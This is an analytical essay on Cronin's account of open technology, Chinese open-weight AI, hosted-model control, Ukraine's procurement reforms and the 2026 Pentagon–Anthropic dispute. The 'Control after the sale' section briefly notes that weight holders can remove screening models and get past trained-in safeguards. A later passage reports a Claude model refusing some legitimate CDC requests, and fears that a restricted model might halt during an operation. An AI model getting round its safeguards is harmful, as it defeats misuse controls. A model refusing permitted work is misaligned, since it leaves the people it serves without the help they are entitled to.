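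Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it took years and cost billions of dollars. The chairs fear that Chinese AI will become just as embedded. DoorDash estimated that it might need six months to replace one model built into a larger system.

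The comparison is only partly convincing. A phone network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, whereas a company can keep running a downloaded model without further contact with the developer. According to IANS, the committees acknowledge that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company hosts the model on American servers. But the model may still contain behavior that ordinary tests miss, and a business may come to rely on future versions that the developer could withhold or start charging for.

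The investigation also complicates the question of where the technology comes from. The chairs conclude that the Chinese government uses policy and capital to support the release of open weights in order to make other countries dependent. They also believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from American models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission likewise describes an "all in" national commitment to open models, and adds that using them across Chinese industry produces data that can improve later models.

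If that is right, state backing makes the technology a weaker fit for Cronin's open model, even though it fits best on access. The nearest precedent in her work is the Kalashnikov, which spread because Moscow chose to share it. But state support probably doesn't fully explain the models' spread. Alibaba and DeepSeek are companies with commercial aims, and by the chairs' own account American firms chose the models for their price, performance and flexibility.

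Open-weight models are also harder to use than hosted ones. Airbnb has engineers and servers, while an individual who wants to run a large model has to rent or buy powerful hardware and learn how to set it up. People can use a hosted model with almost no special hardware or technical skill, but they can suddenly lose access to it.

### The case for open weights in defense

That risk of losing access is the best argument for open weights in military use. A defense ministry could install an open-weight model on its own network, adapt it with secret data, and keep it running whatever its developer or a foreign government decided. An allied ministry that relied on Fable in June 2026 would have lost it within hours, because the American order covered all foreign nationals. Export controls are less of a risk to American forces, but they too might want a model that runs without connecting to a company's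 servers.

Concern about China does not defeat this argument, because the objection is to particular models rather than to open weights. Garbarino and Moolenaar call for a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. They found in November that US developers had not yet matched Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

But publishing the weights of a capable model gives it to adversaries as well as allies. A military that used only open-weight models would also give up several months of progress, which could be decisive in cyber defense. Kahn notes that defenders were eager to use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a comparable model. Open weights therefore look most useful for routine work and as a backup, and least useful where the main advantage is a short lead over an opponent.

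### Control after the sale

Spindel concludes in a review that who created a technology now matters, because the creator can remain involved long after the technology has spread. This helps to explain why the two kinds of AI pose different problems. Alfred Nobel did not collect information on the groups that used dynamite, and he had no further part in what happened after he sold it. By contrast, the Chinese company DJI made drones that sent it location data every time someone launched them. The US military stopped using them in 2017.

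Cronin made a similar point in her reply to the reviewers. She wrote that companies essentially "lend" their products to people, keeping ownership of the software and a connection through which they collect data. She called the resulting dependence "the new feudalism".

Hosted AI gives the maker more control than DJI had. A drone is in its owner's hands, but a hosted model stays on computers the company controls, and every request goes through them. The company can use a smaller AI model to screen requests and refuse suspicious ones. It can also store conversations, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to study and respond to jailbreaks. These defenses are imperfect, and Anthropic says it doubts any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. But a maker that discovers misuse of its hosted model can still respond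 to it, which Nobel could not do.

Once users download a model's weights, the developer has little control over how they use it, as Nobel had little control over dynamite. Users can remove the screening model, and Kahn cites research showing that someone with the weights can always find a way past the safeguards trained into the model itself. The developer doesn't see users' requests, cannot recall the copies, and may not know who has them. In one respect control is harder than it was with dynamite, because each stick had to come from a factory, while copying a file costs almost nothing.

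This difference also helps reconcile Cronin's remark that technology companies are centralizing power with her account of open innovation, in which cheap technology spreads power to individuals and small groups. Hosted AI can do both at once. It gives hundreds of millions of people new abilities, while a handful of companies decide how people may use those abilities and can withdraw them.

The events of June 2026 suggest the companies do not hold this power alone. Cronin's 2023 paper says they have more power than most nation-states, but Anthropic withdrew its two best models within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. A government with jurisdiction over the maker of a hosted model can use the maker's control for its own purposes.

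Open-weight models limit how long that control is useful. Earlier in 2026 a cybersecurity firm reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched Mythos. Kahn thought this was overstated, because GLM-5.2 could find many of the same software flaws but had not been shown to turn them into attacks on its own. But he expected some open model to do this within months. If he is right, restricting a hosted model mainly delays misuse until open-weight developers catch up, and the benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime.

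## What she asks of defense planning and procurement

The Third Offset Strategy was a Pentagon effort of the 2010s to regain military advantage through robotics, autonomy and human-machine teams. Cronin calls it admirable but thinks its planners chose the wrong historical analogy. In the Cold War, the United States offset Soviet advantages in numbers and geography with nuclear weapons and then precision-guided munitions, neither of which the Soviet Union could buy on the open market. She argues that today's planners face threats and opportunities from commercial advances that nobody developed for the military and no state controls.

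Cronin's criticism of the hope for a lasting lead is more convincing than her criticism of the Pentagon's choice of technologies, since drones and autonomy soon became central to the war in Ukraine. Even a lead of a few years can be worth having, and Cronin herself wants the United States to keep its lead in robotics and AI.

Cronin considers nuclear deterrence crucial for managing nuclear weapons but insufficient against technologies that many people can get. Deterrence works best against an identifiable opponent with a lot to lose. Hackers, proxies and small armed groups may be hard to identify, and stealing a database does too little damage to make a threat of nuclear retaliation believable. She expects many such attacks to gradually weaken the United States.

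### Planning, watching and regulating

Cronin wants planners to assume that they will be surprised, so that they do not have to learn everything in battle, as the armies of 1914 did. She does not describe what such a plan would contain. It could leave some money uncommitted, so that commanders can buy what they discover they need during a war.

She also wants the armed forces to watch accessible technologies, and especially the people using them, because new devices affect civilian life before they reach a battlefield. This is sensible, but she does not specify who would do this. A military that tracked what its own citizens did with drones and phones would soon violate the privacy protections she also proposes.

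She considers those protections part of a set of civilian rules that matter as much to national security as to law enforcement. She wants security standards for internet-connected devices, stronger privacy standards, legal rights over personal data, and defenses against online manipulation and the mass theft of databases. If an adversary can attack through a household camera, national defense depends partly on the security of products that the Pentagon neither buys nor inspects.

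In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Deborah Avant warned that regulation could backfire by blocking useful innovation, such as apps to contain COVID-19. She agreed with the statement in Cronin's book that regulation is not strangulation, but thought it left the hard part unanswered, especially since Cronin admitted that policymakers lacked technical skill. Avant also feared that badly designed rules would push well-meaning people into breaking the law.

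Avant also objected that Cronin looked mainly to states to control technology. Companies, academics and civil society groups do this work too, for example by cooperating in the Global Network Initiative to limit online repression and violence. Avant thinks governments are more likely to act well when businesses and civil society groups make their own commitments, partly because narrow interests can capture a state.

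Cronin replied that she had never said only states govern technology. She listed other organizations that work on robotics and AI, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She added that internet governance was a subject for a different book, since some of the devices she studied do not use the web.

Her reply shows that she had not overlooked these institutions, but it does not explain how to write a rule that prevents harm without also preventing useful work. This is probably harder for some of her proposals than for others. Requiring a unique password on every camera costs the maker little and leaves buyers free to experiment, but limiting who may buy a drone would restrict the tinkering she wants the military to learn from.

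### People, contracts and coercion

Cronin believes it is too late to bring leading digital research back inside government on a large scale, so the armed forces need people who understand the companies that do it. She wants unusual talent to be able to move in and out of military service without penalty. She argues, for example, that if only career officers and officials work at Army Futures Command, the Army's modernization headquarters, they will lack the experience to pick out promising commercial technologies and develop doctrine for using them.

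Winning a Pentagon contract is slow, expensive and risky, and the system favors companies that already know it. Cronin writes that most start-ups cannot survive the process, and that commercial markets offer them a quicker way to sell a new idea on a large scale. She wants the government to take on some of the inventors' economic risk and appeal to their ideals.

She doubts that the technology industry's culture is the main obstacle, despite Google employees' 2018 protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. She cites a survey from that year in which 53 percent of Americans under 29 had great confidence in the military. The survey is weak evidence of AI engineers' views, because they are a small and unusual part of that group and because people can have confidence in the military without wanting to build weapons for it.

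Her plan depends on persuasion because she considers it "inherently impossible, as well as undesirable" to coerce companies into serving military aims, as Russia and China do. She gives little direct argument for either claim. She seems to find coercion undesirable because a democracy that used it would be copying authoritarian governments. She probably thinks it is impossible because, as she writes elsewhere, technology companies operate worldwide and are richer than many states.

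Cronin's "impossible" goes too far, though her claim is more convincing for invention than for production. In 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production and turned the factories over to weapons. A factory can make a known weapon under orders, but research depends on people who want to solve the problem and could work elsewhere. Even during the Second World War, Vannevar Bush's research agency had to offer better patent terms to companies that refused its contracts.

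Her proposals contain little practical detail. She does not recommend a type of contract, a share of the budget or a time limit for decisions, or estimate what it would cost to take on inventors' risk. This makes her advice easy to agree with but hard to test, because very different reforms could fit it.

### Ukraine as an example

Three years later, Cronin (2023) explained what she had in mind much more concretely in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*. She credits Ukraine's survival partly to the way its government, companies and citizens combined commercial and military technologies. She divides the resulting system into data collection, connection, analysis and action.

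Satellites, phones and small drones collected the data. In the first month of the invasion, 260,000 people used the government's Diia app to report Russian activity, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. Ukraine had fielded 6,000 commercial drones for surveillance by May 2022. A year later it was using up drones much as armies use up ammunition, losing about 10,000 a month by the estimate of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank.

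SpaceX's Starlink satellite service and hundreds of Ukrainian phone and internet providers connected the people and devices. Chatbots checked and ranked citizens' reports, while programs from companies such as Palantir and Clearview AI tracked equipment and identified faces. With this intelligence, commanders followed Russian forces on a shared digital map called Delta, and soldiers used another program, GIS Arta, to send target coordinates to drones, mortars and artillery.

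In one of Cronin's cases, open and closed technologies worked together. Molfar, an open-source intelligence company, took two and a half hours to identify a Russian brigade's base from public images on journalists' Telegram channels, using Google Maps and Street View. A month later Ukrainian forces struck the Russians with an American rocket system, a product of conventional military procurement that the public cannot buy.

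Cronin wanted Western governments to help Ukraine innovate faster, rather than expect conscripts to master Western combined-arms tactics quickly. She also urged democracies to teach their citizens, before a war begins, to use digital technology well and resist manipulation. She wrote that advanced conventional weapons would be "necessary but not sufficient". Her article explains how Ukraine's network operated but cannot show how much the network contributed to the country's survival compared with Western weapons or Russian mistakes.

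It also has little on how the government bought these things. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers this. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, had advised the Ukrainian government and interviewed officials, soldiers and companies. Before 2022, state-owned enterprises dominated the industry, and about 95 percent of purchases under the main defense order were classified. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had lasted twenty years or more with little or no result. Bondar's estimates show how much faster each stage became after the invasion.

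| Stage | Before the 2022 invasion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | Weeks to 6 months |
| Approval for use | 1 to 2 years | Up to 3 months; often 2 weeks for drones |
| Contracting | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

Ukraine also reduced companies' risk. Drone makers could receive up to 70 percent of a contract's cost in advance, and in December 2024 the government set aside $650 million for military units to buy drones directly over the next eleven months. This let people who knew conditions on their part of the front choose the drones. About 500 defense companies now supply the military, most of them founded after 2022.

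The table probably overstates what the new rules achieved, because a small drone takes less time to develop than most of the weapons Ukraine bought before. War also sped up the older, state-owned part of the industry, which took the Palianytsia cruise missile from concept to prototype in a year and a half. Ukraine accepted lighter testing and less transparent negotiated contracts, which a peacetime government might not, and the simplified approvals will expire when the war ends. Still, CSIS provides good evidence for Cronin's view that start-ups will supply an army if the government makes it financially possible.

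Ukraine's reliance on private companies was a more serious problem than Cronin suggested. She noted that SpaceX had tried to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive operations, but reported only minor disruption. She thought the network was hard to destroy because it had so many phone and internet providers. That reasoning does not apply to Starlink, which had no comparable substitute. Starlink is easy to use, but SpaceX can restrict it remotely, much as an AI company can restrict a hosted model.

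Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, give this dependence more weight. At least eighteen American technology companies were supporting Ukraine by February 2024. Such companies keep control of the software an army uses to make decisions, and their interests may change if they find better business elsewhere. Ukraine responded partly by expanding Delta. Cronin attributes the program to Ukrainian private industry, while Bienvenue and colleagues call it the government's own platform, but by either account it made Ukraine less dependent on foreign suppliers.

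They also report that Ukraine banned official use of Telegram in September 2024 because Russia could intercept or exploit its data. Cronin had listed Telegram among the apps citizens used to report Russian movements. A state that adopts a popular commercial service gains access to its users but also takes on its weaknesses. Cronin's advice to draw on open technology therefore needs a second step, in which the state decides which services it must eventually be able to replace.

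### American purchasing and personnel

American procurement changed much less than Ukraine's in the years after Cronin's first article. According to CSIS, venture-backed companies received less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $411 billion in contracts in 2023, compared with 0.5 percent of $373 billion in 2010. These figures omit large commercial suppliers such as Microsoft but are a reasonable guide to how start-ups fared. The combatant commands, which direct American forces in wartime, controlled only about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

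The second Trump administration moved closer to Cronin's advice. An executive order in April 2025 told the Pentagon to give first preference to commercial products and use faster types of contracts. That July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy small drones and reclassified the drones as consumable supplies. In December the Pentagon announced a program of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones.

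These measures resemble Ukraine's, except that American law bars the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones such as the DJI models that Ukrainian soldiers used. The House chairs' proposal on Chinese AI would put a similar limit on federal contract work. The Pentagon therefore has to help build up American makers of a product that most other buyers can already get cheaply. It wants the low prices and rapid improvement of an open market, but with control over where the goods come from.

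In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to serve as part-time advisers. This partly fits Cronin's proposal to let outsiders enter the military without climbing through every rank. But it brings in only a few senior people, and some come from companies that sell to the Pentagon, which creates a risk of conflicts of interest. It also doesn't help officers who want to spend two years at a start-up but fear losing a promotion.

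There is no good evidence that Cronin influenced any of these changes. According to the biography attached to her 2023 article, she often advises senior levels of the US government, but it doesn't include what she recommended or whether anyone followed it. Some of the ideas also predate her work. Congress had authorized Commercial Solutions Openings, a faster way to buy commercial technology, in the defense law for fiscal year 2017. Cronin supported her complaint about contracts with 2019 Senate testimony by the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology. She and the later reformers probably drew on the same debate.

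### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tested Cronin's view of coercion in 2026, when it tried to make Anthropic change its terms for supplying AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

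The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

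Courts have since disagreed about the government's actions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges ruled two to one that the Pentagon's decision was reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. They took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

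On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

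The judges' disagreement depends partly on how much control an AI company keeps over its model. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into the government version of Claude, could not directly see how the Pentagon used it and could enforce its restrictions only by contract. Anthropic has far more control over the hosted models it sells to the public. But a model can refuse a request because of its training, even if its maker does nothing. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court's concern is therefore plausible, but it applies to other companies' models too. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

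The dispute shows that Cronin's word "impossible" was wrong if she meant that an American government could not attempt coercion. It gives some support to the narrower claim that coercion is a poor way to get what the military wants. Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon turned to a company willing to make a deal. The government still needed the technology. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and it was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work when Lin ruled. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the case cannot show whether a direct legal order would have worked.

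Pressure on one company can also change the behavior of others. Vincent (2026) reports in the defense news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A founder deciding whether to work with the Pentagon now has to consider that a disagreement over terms could drive away the company's other customers. That adds to the economic risk that Cronin wanted the government to reduce to attract start-ups.

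Hegseth had a serious argument for not letting a supplier hold a veto over the military. In a democracy, elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces fight within the law. But the Pentagon could have acted on that principle by buying from someone else, which Lin wrote it was free to do. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic went much further than refusing to buy its product.

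The case also complicates Cronin's belief that the main obstacles are economic. Anthropic wanted military work, and its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The parties disagreed over two uses that the company considered unsafe or wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that these concerns extended beyond one company. Avant's point that companies also govern technology applies here, since Anthropic was trying to limit military conduct through a contract.

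James Marks, a retired Army major general, argues that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure. In his opinion piece *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026), he praises defense leaders for working with several AI companies, including developers of open-weight models. With enough suppliers, the Pentagon can let one company refuse a particular use and buy from another instead of trying to compel the first. If all the leading companies refused the same use, the government would have to change its plans, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies.
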